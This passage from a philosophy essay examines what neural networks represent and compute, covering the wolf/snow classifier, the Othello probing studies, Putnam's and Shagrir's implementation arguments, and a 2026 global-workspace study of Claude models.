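Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and $H(Z\mid u)$ is what remains once $u$ is known. Half the training photos show wolves, so the uncertainty beforehand is one bit. Knowing $u$ removes all of it, so $u$ carries one bit about wolves. It also carries one bit about snow, so measuring information can't show which one $u$ represents. In a new set with equal numbers of wolves in snow, wolves on grass, huskies in snow and huskies on grass, $u$ would carry one bit about snow and none about wolves. But someone has to decide which set to use for the measurement, and even the new set would not distinguish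 snow from "a large white area".

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that a rock conveys information just as a thermometer does, but only the thermometer seems to have the function of representing temperature. In this usage, a representation can be false, unlike information.

### What training selected and what later layers do

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain representation in terms of information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) calls his project the most sustained attempt to close the gap between the two, but finds a difficulty in his account of the learning period. Dretske held that a state acquires its content while the system is learning and can misrepresent only afterwards. A standard objection is that the learning period excludes too little from that content. No husky in snow appeared during training, but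 one would have turned $u$ on if it had.

For a network, we can work out how training would have responded to the photo. If the photo had been labeled "husky", the output would have been wrong, and training would have changed the weights. This is a reason to say that $u$ represents wolves and not snow. But if a labeler had mistakenly called the husky a wolf, training would not have changed $u$. So the same reasoning also supports saying that $u$ represents "something that labelers call a wolf".

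Nicholas Shea bases content on function. In his theory, a representation stands in some exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation, and takes part in internal processes that help the system perform a task. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains that the task must be a robust behavior that selection or learning has stabilized. Training can do this for a network, as evolution can for an animal. If the classifier's task is to tell wolves from huskies, $u$ helped because it correlated with wolves, and its correlation with snow helped only because snow went with wolves. Shea's theory therefore seems to favor "wolf" as the content of $u$, which would mean that $u$ misrepresents the husky in snow.

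Other functional theories would disagree. Harding notes that some usually do not count a state as misrepresenting when it responds wrongly only because the environment has changed. On such a theory, $u$ is responding to snow as training shaped it to, and the photo is just unusual. Language models complicate this further because they go through several stages of training with different objectives, so anyone who appeals to their function has to say which stage set it.

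A different approach is to look at what the rest of the system does with the state. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behavior. In his example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing he does with the map involves ink.

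Yetman calls a behavior "robust" if it holds up when conditions change slightly. When someone changes the background, the classifier's output follows the snow rather than the animal. His conditions therefore favor "snow", the opposite of what Shea's theory seems to imply.

Both sides could agree on every photo, weight and training step, so another experiment on the classifier would not settle their disagreement. "Wolf" helps explain why training kept the unit, and "snow" predicts how the unit will respond to new photos. Either description can be useful if whoever uses it says which relation "represents" stands for. Otherwise, the claim that the network represents wolves fails Botha's requirement that a claim be specific enough to test.

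### Probes and interventions

Harding offers criteria that researchers can apply to real language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform a task, and if the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. She imagines a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb, but this makes sense only if a model can represent a word's part of speech incorrectly.

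To test for information, researchers train a probe on the activations from many inputs and then try it on inputs it has not seen. If the probe's average loss is $L$, measured in bits by the standard formula (cross-entropy), then

$$I(h;Z)\;\ge\;H(Z)-L,$$

where $h$ stands for the activations. If the property is as uncertain as a coin toss and the loss is 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about it.

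A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, and a powerful probe may even compute the property itself from information that the network never combined. Researchers can reduce this risk by using simple probes and by comparing the results with those from a probe on an untrained network. If a probe fails, the information might still be there in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

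To test whether a system uses the information its activations carry about a property, Harding would reduce that information while leaving everything else unchanged, then check whether the system's performance gets worse. Both reducing the information and leaving everything else unchanged are hard. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the information, even when every weight is available, and Harding does not expect any single probe to decode it the same way. She therefore requires the intervention to reduce the information for every plausible probe, and she considers it an open problem which probes are plausible.

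The other difficulty is that the same activations carry information about many properties. A model that predicts "waves" rather than "wave" in "The man with the children waves at us" may be using both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure, and an intervention on one could disturb the other. This problem is extreme in the classifier, where setting $u$ to zero removes the information about both wolves and snow. The experiment therefore shows that $u$ matters without showing what it represents.

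Both contents also pass Harding's test of possible misrepresentation. Activating for a husky in snow would be an error if the unit represents "wolf", and activating for white sand would be an error if it represents "snow". Harding's criteria, which she does not present as necessary and sufficient conditions, can rule out a bad proposal but can also allow more than one good one.

Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of his conditions. He argues that if a map of Toronto shows only the highways correctly, a driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map, so inaccuracy doesn't always explain failure. This is true, but Harding's criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and the map misrepresents the side streets. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes how researchers could deliberately produce an error. If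 they put a network into its state for "these two are the same" when the inputs differ, and the network then gives the wrong answer, it is natural to say it misrepresents the inputs.

### The Othello network

The best-known experiments on what a network represents involve the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random legal games. The model received only lists of moves, such as "E3", not the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. The rate was 0.02% for a model trained without any games that began with C5,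 one of the four possible opening moves. Yetman takes this as evidence that the model was not looking up memorized games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in a nonlinear way.

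To test whether the model used this information, they changed its activations until the probe reported a different state for one square. Then they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. For boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

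The unreachable boards help show whether the model's states represent the board or only sets of move sequences. No legal sequence of moves leads to these boards, yet the board still predicts what the model does. A skeptic might suggest that the states represent only move sequences, since the moves determine the board, but here there is no legal sequence for the states to represent.

### "Black" or "mine"

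In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes on the same model but labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. These probes were 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for linear probes that read color.

A little algebra shows why the labels made such a difference. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let $p$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

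$$m=p\,c,\qquad c=p\,m.$$

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert a "mine" label into a color label, or the reverse. Converting to color multiplies the turn $p$ by the "mine" label $m$, which is equivalent to exclusive or, and no linear probe can compute that from $p$ and $m$. A nonlinear probe can, so it can recover color from a network that stores only "mine" and the turn. A linear color probe can still tell occupied squares from empty ones, which would account for much of its 75% accuracy.

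"Black" and "mine" are different contents, although they are interchangeable in any single Othello position. On black's turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from "yours" to "mine", so the successful interventions by Li and colleagues support both descriptions. Over a whole game, however, a black disc that nobody captures remains black but switches between "mine" and "yours" with every move. It therefore makes sense to ask which content a given direction represents.

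The directions that Nanda and colleagues found represent "mine", meaning that a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is. The same direction works on both players' turns, whereas a direction read as "black" would have to switch to meaning "white" after each move. Adding this direction to the model's activations changed its predictions as expected, with 0.10 errors per position compared with 2.72 without the change. Nanda and colleagues also found components of the model that gather information only from the current player's earlier moves, and others that gather it only from the opponent's.

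*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives a reason to expect this result. Finding the legal moves requires knowing only whose disc is whose, so the task doesn't require a separate record of color. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the model as having a player-relative code instead of one for black and white. Nanda and colleagues think their finding doesn't contradict the earlier one, and they are right about what information the activations contain. The activations do carry color, but recovering it requires combining "mine" with whose turn it is, and neither set of experiments showed that the later layers do this.

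Nanda and colleagues concluded more generally that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". They imagined a network with a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. These two descriptions always agree, because each distance has exactly one square, so the example is a better case of two descriptions of one content than "black" and "mine" are.

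Later studies mostly support the player-relative account. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found the linear code even in a single-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained models from seven families, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and also found evidence that they learn the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (November 2025) summarized the accepted view that the model first updates its record of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

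That picture is too simple for the second half of the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from around move 30, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Changing the board code still changed the predictions in late positions, so the model was still using it. They suggested that the model has more than one way of finding legal moves. The claim that the model represents the board may therefore be true throughout a game, even if using the board is only part of how the model chooses its moves.

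### A mirrored board

Quine's problem remains for the directions that pass these tests. Suppose we exchange the letter and the number in the name of every square, so that A4 becomes D1 and D1 becomes A4, which reflects the board across a diagonal. The four starting discs look the same, the opening moves C5, D6, E3 and F4 trade places, and every legal game becomes another legal game. Someone could then claim that the direction we call "A4 is mine" really represents D1, and that the model's move "A4" also refers to D1. This interpretation fits every probe and intervention as well as the usual one does.

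The convention that "A4" names a particular square rules out the mirrored reading, but this is a fact about people who write down games, not about the model. Even that convention barely helps to decide between the readings for the 20 million training games, because a program generated them without a physical board. It seems best to say that the two readings attribute the same structure to the model under different names. Under both, there is a definite fact about which squares are in line with each other.

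Yetman describes an experiment with colors that has a similar structure. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical color codes with color names, then asked it to name colors from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they shifted all the pairings systematically, preserving the relations between colors, the model did about as well, at 36%. When they paired codes and names at random, the rate was 13%. The model could use the structure of color space regardless of which colors the names referred to. According to Harding, Pavlick thinks that a state's role inside the model determines part of its meaning, and that causal links to the world must determine what it refers to.

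### Content as a gloss

In *Deflating Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan argues that theorists expect too much of content, which is what an internal state is about. In her view, a computational theory describes real internal states and the mathematical function they compute. Content, such as an edge or a wolf, is a gloss the theorist adds to connect the computation to the ability it is supposed to explain. The gloss may change with the theorist's purpose.

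Egan's view fits the wolf classifier well. The unit $u$ computes a definite function of the pixels, and we can usefully call it a wolf detector when explaining its success in training and a snow detector when predicting its mistakes. Egan does not have to accept every gloss, since "snow" leads to correct predictions about new photos and "Tuesday" does not. But if she is right, no further fact makes either "wolf" or "snow" the true content, so the unit's content is indeterminate between them even though the facts about what turns it on are determinate.

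Chomsky's position is more radical, because he thinks the representations in his theory need not be about anything. Adger (2021), in *What are Linguistic Representations?*, defends this reading and traces it to Chomsky's work of 1955. Linguists at that time used symbols to represent properties of speech. Chomsky kept the word "representation" but made the higher levels of grammar into independent systems of symbols that did not stand for anything in the sounds of speech. Adger compares a syntactic structure to a molecule. A structure in the mind can be a noun phrase, described at a more abstract level than the physiology of the brain, without being about a noun phrase, just as two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom are not about water.

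Georges Rey disagrees, although he defends much of Chomsky's approach. Adger quotes him at length to reply to him. Rey holds that the mind computes over representations *of* noun phrases, phonemes and so on, and that these things do not exist, just as people can think about Zeus although there is no such god. He argues that phonemes are not in the sound waves, and that it would be "lunacy" to put everything we think about inside the brain. He also argues that grammar and hearing need a "common coin". A child has to hear noises *as* phonemes, and the brain can't detect phonemes the way it detects loudness, because they are not physical properties of the noise.

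Adger answers that linguists claim the mind is partly made of noun phrases, not that noun phrases are objects of thought. He also accuses Rey of assuming what he needs to prove, since phonemes and noun phrases seem too mysterious for the brain to detect only if they are something other than brain states. This is a fair reply to the argument about Zeus, but it doesn't fully explain what it is to *mishear* a phoneme. On Rey's view, the listener's state represents a phoneme that the speaker did not intend. Adger can say that the sound caused an unusual state, but he needs some standard by which that state was the wrong one.

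The Othello model raises the same issue. Its training games had no physical board, so Rey could say that it represents a board that doesn't exist, while Adger could say that its states simply have the structure of a board. The two readings would agree about the result of every experiment, but they would describe errors differently. When the probe reads "mine" for a disc that is the opponent's, Rey could call this a false representation. Adger could call it a state that doesn't match the moves so far, and use the rules of Othello to explain why that counts as an error. Little of the explanation seems to depend on which reading is right.

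### Whether dropping content escapes Botha's test

If no internal state is about anything, the question of whether a state represents wolves or snow does not arise. But this does not answer Botha's objection to Chomsky, which was about vehicles, the things that carry content. Adger, quoting Chomsky, writes that mental structures correspond "in some manner" to physiological ones. He leaves open whether the relevant properties are those of neurons, the insides of cells or electrical oscillations, so he does not answer the objection either.

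The Othello model does much better on this test. A probe's weights specify a direction, and Nanda and colleagues checked their probes on 1,000 games not used in training. The attribution also implies what should happen when someone changes the activations along that direction. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this for flipped discs and for discs erased from the board, a change that Li and colleagues had not tried. None of these checks requires deciding whether the board exists or whether the model's states are really about it.

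But the researchers needed ideas about content to find the vehicle. Li and colleagues looked for color and concluded that the code was nonlinear, whereas Nanda and colleagues found a direction when they looked for "mine". Content may also be needed to say what counts as one vehicle. To change the model's predictions, Nanda and colleagues had to intervene at several layers, where the directions for a given square were similar but not identical. They treated these as one representation because each marked the same square as "mine". Someone who doesn't appeal to content would need another reason to group them, such as the way each layer passes its result to the next.

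## Which function a system computes, and what follows for claims about mind

On Egan's view, the content of a state is a gloss, but which mathematical function a system computes is a matter of fact. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already attacked the second idea. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. In 1990, Searle argued that one can see any physical system as carrying out any computation, and that under the right interpretation his wall was running the word processor WordStar. If they were right, the claim that a network computes some function would be true but uninformative, because a rock would compute the same function.

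### Putnam's rock

Putnam's argument concerns finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next, like a traffic light that goes from green to yellow to red and back to green. An object *implements* an automaton if some mapping pairs the object's physical states with the automaton's states, so that physical causes and effects follow the automaton's rule. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument with an automaton that takes no input and alternates between states A and B:

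1. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it.
2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes. Let $s_1$ be the collection of all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ the collection for the second minute, and so on. By step 1, these collections don't overlap.
3. Say that the rock is in state $a$ whenever it is in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$, and in state $b$ whenever it is in $s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$.
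4. Map $a$ to A and $b$ to B. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, exactly as the automaton requires.

The same argument works for any other automaton without inputs, since step 3 can group the minutes however the automaton's rule requires. Many people in cognitive science and AI hold that anything that implements the right automaton has a mind. Combined with Putnam's result, this view would imply that every rock has a mind.

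Some critics object that a state like "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" is unnatural. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states, so he objects instead that the mapping describes only what happened on one occasion. If a truck had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that belongs to neither group. And if the automaton has a further state C that it didn't visit in those seven minutes, the mapping doesn't match C to any condition of the rock or specify what would follow it. To implement an automaton, an object has to make the transition the rule specifies from every state, including states it never happens to be in.

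### Why counterfactuals are not enough

Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a long series of states, and a dial, which is any part that stays where it is put. We can map the clock's successive states, with the dial at 1, to the sequence that starts from state A. If that sequence never reaches state C, we map the clock's states with the dial at 2 to C and whatever follows it. The rock would now make the right transition from every state, including those that never come up, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each state has only one possible successor, so nothing the machine does can depend on what happens to it.

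Putnam also had a second result, for automata with inputs and outputs. He granted that a rock lacks the right inputs and outputs, but argued that any object that has them implements the automaton. Chalmers illustrates how strange this would be by comparing a machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives with one that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If Putnam is right, the first machine also implements the second one's computation. Functionalism, the theory that having a mind is a matter of internal organization, would then reduce to behaviorism, the theory that only outward behavior matters.

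Putnam's argument for this also leaves out what would have happened with different inputs, and Chalmers again finds that a small addition fixes it. If the simple machine has a dial and a record of every input, each history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state. We can map each of those states to the state the prime tester would have reached after the same inputs, so the mapping is correct for every possible input.

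Chalmers's solution is to require separate parts. He defines an automaton whose state is a list, $[S^1, S^2, \dots, S^n]$, with a rule for how each entry changes. To implement it, an object needs a distinct physical region for each entry, and the regions must follow the rules in every combination, including combinations that never actually occur. The simple machine's record of inputs doesn't have this structure. A false implementation is still possible, but each region would have to store the contents of all the others at every step. With three regions, the records would triple in length each time, and after 100 steps they would be

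$$3^{100}\approx 5\times 10^{47}$$

times as long as at the start, too large for the known universe.

This convincingly answers Putnam and Searle for any object that could exist, but Chalmers admits two problems. The impossibly large system still meets his definition, and he thinks it shouldn't. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition but doesn't work out the details. The requirement for distinct regions may also be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves a variable around as space becomes free. But he can't just drop this requirement, because each entry could then be an arbitrary grouping of states of the whole object. The object would no longer need interacting parts, and the definition would be as weak as before.

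### One device, two logic gates

A more modest argument survives Chalmers's reply. It holds only that some devices compute two functions, either of which could equally well be called *the* function the device computes, not that everything computes everything. The philosopher Oron Shagrir gave a well-known example in 2001. An electronic device has two input wires and one output wire, each of which can carry a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

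Suppose that we want to describe the device in terms of 0 and 1, with low as 0 and high as 1. We still have to decide what to do with the middle band. (The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows cover all nine cases.)

| Inputs | Output | Counting middle as 0 | Counting middle as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
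| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

In the third column, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. In the fourth, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. Both descriptions are correct for every possible input, and Chalmers's conditions allow both. Each input and output has its own wire, and the groupings consist of neighboring voltages, unlike Putnam's strange groupings.

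Shagrir's example is easy to confuse with a simpler one. An ordinary AND gate has two voltage bands and gives a high output only when both inputs are high. If we call high 0 and low 1, the same gate computes OR. These two descriptions divide the voltages in the same place and only exchange the names. In Shagrir's example the descriptions divide the voltages in different places, so each one groups together voltages that the other separates.

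Shagrir responds that the device has both structures, and that what its states represent in the task it performs determines which structure is its computation. If it is part of a fire alarm in which middle and high both mean "smoke", it computes OR. This works if we already know what the states represent, but that can be hard to settle, as with the wolf classifier. It also doesn't help anyone who wants to explain what states represent by first saying what the system computes.

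Other philosophers, the mechanists, think that the physical mechanism determines what a system computes, without any appeal to content. In 2018, Joe Dewhurst argued that the computation depends only on which physical differences the device responds to. Here those are the differences between three voltage bands, and "AND" and "OR" are interpretations that we add. His view removes the indeterminacy, but if the exact voltages matter, two calculators built for different voltages never perform the same computation, and if they don't, he has to explain why we may ignore them but not the difference between middle and high.

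Many mechanists avoid this by also looking at what the device is connected to. A lamp on the output wire that lights only at high voltage responds as it would to an AND gate, while a lamp that also lights at middle voltage responds as it would to an OR gate. Piccinini, in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, makes a broader case for evidence of this kind. He adds a fourth level to Marr's three, called the computational architecture, which is the organized set of components that process a system's representations. He argues that neuroscientists need to find the brain's architecture to identify the right representations and algorithms, so findings about neurons aren't just details of implementation. That seems right, but such evidence doesn't always leave one answer, because both lamps could be connected to the same wire.

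The remaining response is that the device computes both functions, which is the most sensible answer for the device on its own. Anyone who knows the rule for three bands can derive both the AND table and the OR table from it, so the two descriptions are as compatible as "it adds" and "it adds by carrying". They would conflict only if the device had to compute exactly one function of zeros and ones, and no fact about the isolated device supports that requirement.

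### What a network's designers settle

Unlike with rocks, people have fixed much of the interpretation of neural networks in advance. Engineers decided which voltages in a chip stand for 0 and 1 and how strings of zeros and ones stand for numbers. Designers chose the arithmetic that the network performs and the table that pairs each token with a number. Given these conventions, a language model assigns definite probabilities after any text, including texts that nobody has tried, so Putnam's argument does not undermine claims at this level.

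But no convention covers the quantities that a network acquires in training. The hidden unit $h_1$ in the exclusive-or network takes the values 0, 1 and 2, which are like Shagrir's low, middle and high. If we group 1 with 0, the unit indicates whether both inputs are on (AND). If we group 1 with 2, it indicates whether at least one is on (OR). The designers stipulated what the network's inputs and output mean, but that stipulation is compatible with both groupings.

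The output is $h_1-2h_2$, so if we hold $h_2$ at 0, the values 0, 1 and 2 of $h_1$ give three different outputs. Describing $h_1$ as AND or as OR therefore leaves out a distinction the network uses. The mechanists' advice to look at the connections works here, but it doesn't settle the older dispute about whether the network computes with $h_1$ or with $h_1-h_2$.

Larger networks also raise a problem for Chalmers's requirement of separate parts, because features that are directions in activation space share units. If we allow variables to overlap, we need some other limit on how researchers may choose them, because without any limit they can make a network fit almost any algorithm.

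Designers' conventions also cannot settle whether a network has a mind. An engineer can rename the outputs of an exclusive-or network so that 1 means "the inputs are the same", and the network then computes a different function. This is harmless in engineering. But if having a mind depended on which function a system computes, and that function depended on the engineer's choice of names, the engineer could give a machine a mind or take it away without changing the machine.

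### Indeterminate minds

The AND/OR example threatens any theory on which minds depend on computation. The argument runs:

1. Whether a system is conscious, or has a certain belief, depends only on which computation it performs.
2. For some systems, no fact determines which of two computations is the one they perform.
3. One of the two could be sufficient for consciousness, or for that belief, while the other is not.
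4. So there could be a system for which no fact determines whether it is conscious or has the belief.

Many people find the conclusion easier to accept for belief than for consciousness. There may be no fact about whether a dog believes its owner is a lawyer's client or just that its owner is busy. But it is hard to imagine there being no fact about whether someone is in pain.

Chalmers would reject the second step. A system performs every computation it implements, and he thinks there is an objective fact about which ones it implements. If two of them are each sufficient for a mind, the system has two minds. He therefore suggests ascribing a mind to a system together with an automaton it implements, instead of to the system alone. His example is a future computer that runs two complex AI programs at once. He gives the same reply to Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese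 follows written rules for answering Chinese questions. The man's brain implements one automaton and the marks on paper implement another, so the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that nothing there understands it.

Shagrir argues that this reply leaves open the possibility that a single system has several different minds. The available theories of implementation allow a system, consistently with the laws of nature, to implement several complex automata at the same time. If implementing the right automaton is sufficient for a mind, each of these automata might give the system a different one. Shagrir regards this as a reason to doubt that implementing an automaton is sufficient.

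The three-band gate doesn't show by itself that this happens on a large scale. Most programs need a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. When a middle voltage reaches a NOT gate, the output must be high (1) if middle counts as 0, and low (0) if middle counts as 1. No gate can do both, so we can't apply both readings throughout a machine that contains a NOT gate. Devices with four or more bands avoid this problem, since each band can stand for a different pair of values. But a machine built from them is very much like Chalmers's computer with two programs, and it would be less surprising if such a machine had two minds.

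Swapping the names 0 and 1 everywhere gives another consistent description of a machine of any size, including one with NOT gates. The swap turns every AND gate into an OR gate and every OR gate into an AND gate. But the pattern of causes and effects is the same under both descriptions, so someone who thinks minds depend on this pattern can say there is only one mind.

Chalmers's use of counterfactuals faces another objection. In 1989, Tim Maudlin imagined a conscious system with a part that happens to be inactive. Blocking that part changes what the system would do in other circumstances, so it changes which automaton the system implements. It is hard to believe that this could change the system's experience, since nothing actually happening in the system has changed. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, uses a similar argument against Chalmers. He argues that, over a limited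 time, every open system goes through the trace of a program's run, which is the series of states the run actually passes through. This is a weaker claim than Putnam's conclusion that every open system implements every automaton. But if only the trace matters for experience, Putnam's rock is a problem again.

Chalmers answers that a wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same states he goes through in his life and still not think, because thinking requires the ability to respond differently to different events. This answer is convincing for thought and belief, which we ascribe to people partly because of what they would do. It is less convincing for an experience that lasts one second, and Chalmers says Maudlin's argument needs separate treatment.

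One can also reject the first step, that minds depend only on computation. Some theories of consciousness say they also depend on physical organization or biology. If so, indeterminacy about computation doesn't make minds indeterminate. But then no analysis of what a network computes could show that it is conscious.

### A workspace in a language model

The most prominent recent claim connecting a network's computations with consciousness comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that these models contain something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists find in the brain. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (July 6, 2026), notes that most of what the brain does, such as controlling breathing, is invisible to us, but that we can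 describe and reason with a mental image or a deliberate plan. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain consists of many specialized processors that work separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them.

The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes two meanings of "conscious". A state is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with pain. Gurnee and colleagues make their claim about access consciousness and take no position on phenomenal consciousness.

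Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, looks for states that the model is disposed to put into words. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in a text. A small change to it affects the last layer at that position and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these effects over positions and over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

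Multiplying this by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the "spider" direction makes the model, on average, more likely to output "spider" now or later. The "J-space" is the set of all activations one can build by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main results concern what happens when someone exchanges one of these directions for another:

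- **Reports:** The model chose a sport and was about to name soccer. After an exchange of "soccer" for "rugby", it said rugby.
- **Reasoning:** Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8. After an exchange of "spider" for "ant", it answered 6, although neither animal's name appeared in the question. Exchanges like this one changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases.
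- **Use for many purposes:** The same exchange of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Over a wider range of topics, exchanges worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when they were twice as strong.
- **Routine processing:** When the model was reading a Spanish passage, an exchange of "Spanish" for "French" made it say that the passage was in French and name Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it went on writing in Spanish.

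The J-lens selects directions by their effect on speech, but Gurnee and colleagues found that the same directions also matter for silent reasoning, which the lens was not designed to detect. To check whether other directions would do as well, they used a separate method to find a direction for the unspoken step in each of 90 questions, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in 6% when they kept the J-space part from changing as a result.

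Anthropic was studying its own models, but it invited outside researchers to comment. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses from neuroscientists and philosophers. In it, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also independently replicates some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

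### What "workspace" refers to

The J-space does well on Botha's test because anyone can calculate whether an activation belongs to it, given a model, a layer, a set of texts and a limit on the number of directions. Some of these choices are loose. Gurnee and colleagues call the limit of 25 "somewhat arbitrary" and vary it between experiments. They place the workspace between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model, but concede that they drew the later boundary somewhat after the fact. They had no principled definition of what separates a workspace state from one that is about to produce a word.

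The workspace is harder to identify, because Gurnee and colleagues think the J-space only approximates it. The J-lens has one direction for each token, and the list of tokens is a convention that designers chose before training. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have a token, while "sheepdog" may have none. In a commentary in the same collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long use "W-space" for the workspace the model might really have, which perhaps has a single representation for dogs and another for sheepdogs.

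Nobody has yet said how to tell whether a direction belongs to the W-space, so failed experiments are hard to interpret. For example, exchanging one number word for another often had little effect. Gurnee and colleagues say the model may compute with small numbers outside the workspace, or its workspace may represent numbers by directions that the J-lens misses. Without an independent criterion for the workspace, failed experiments need not count against the claim, even though successful ones support it. Botha made the same complaint about Chomsky and Lasnik's filters.

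The J-space also fails Chalmers's condition on parts as written, because it shares its units with everything else and so is not a separate component. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, expect the brain's workspace to have its own neurons with long-distance connections, but they consider this difference an unimportant detail of implementation. In the exchanges, researchers could change what the model reports and reasons with while its routine processing continued as before, which gives some reason to relax Chalmers's definition.

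Butlin and his co-authors separate three things "the model has a workspace" could mean. They think there is strong evidence for the weakest claim, that some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with common mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They find the evidence for this suggestive but inconclusive, because the J-lens selects directions with large effects on later processing and so might collect representations that have little else in common. The strongest claim is that the stream is a workspace as the theory describes it, which also requires specialized modules that receive the broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that the model has such modules.

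Unlike in the AND/OR case, the three claims lead to different predictions, and researchers could learn which of them are true, for example by finding out how information enters the J-space. For now, the evidence does not settle which kind of workspace the model has, if any. Researchers can give "workspace" a definite referent by saying which claim they mean and how to recognize the mechanisms it requires.

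### Lists of indicators

In 2023, Butlin, Long and others proposed assessing AI systems for consciousness by checking them for indicators, which are computational properties drawn from several scientific theories of consciousness. The indicators from global workspace theory are specialized modules, a bottleneck of limited capacity, broadcast to all the modules, and a selection process that depends on what the workspace already contains. Butlin and his co-authors call the new results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced, but they remain very uncertain whether these models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache see less of a gap between having a workspace and being conscious, because their theory holds that being conscious of something consists only in its entering the workspace.

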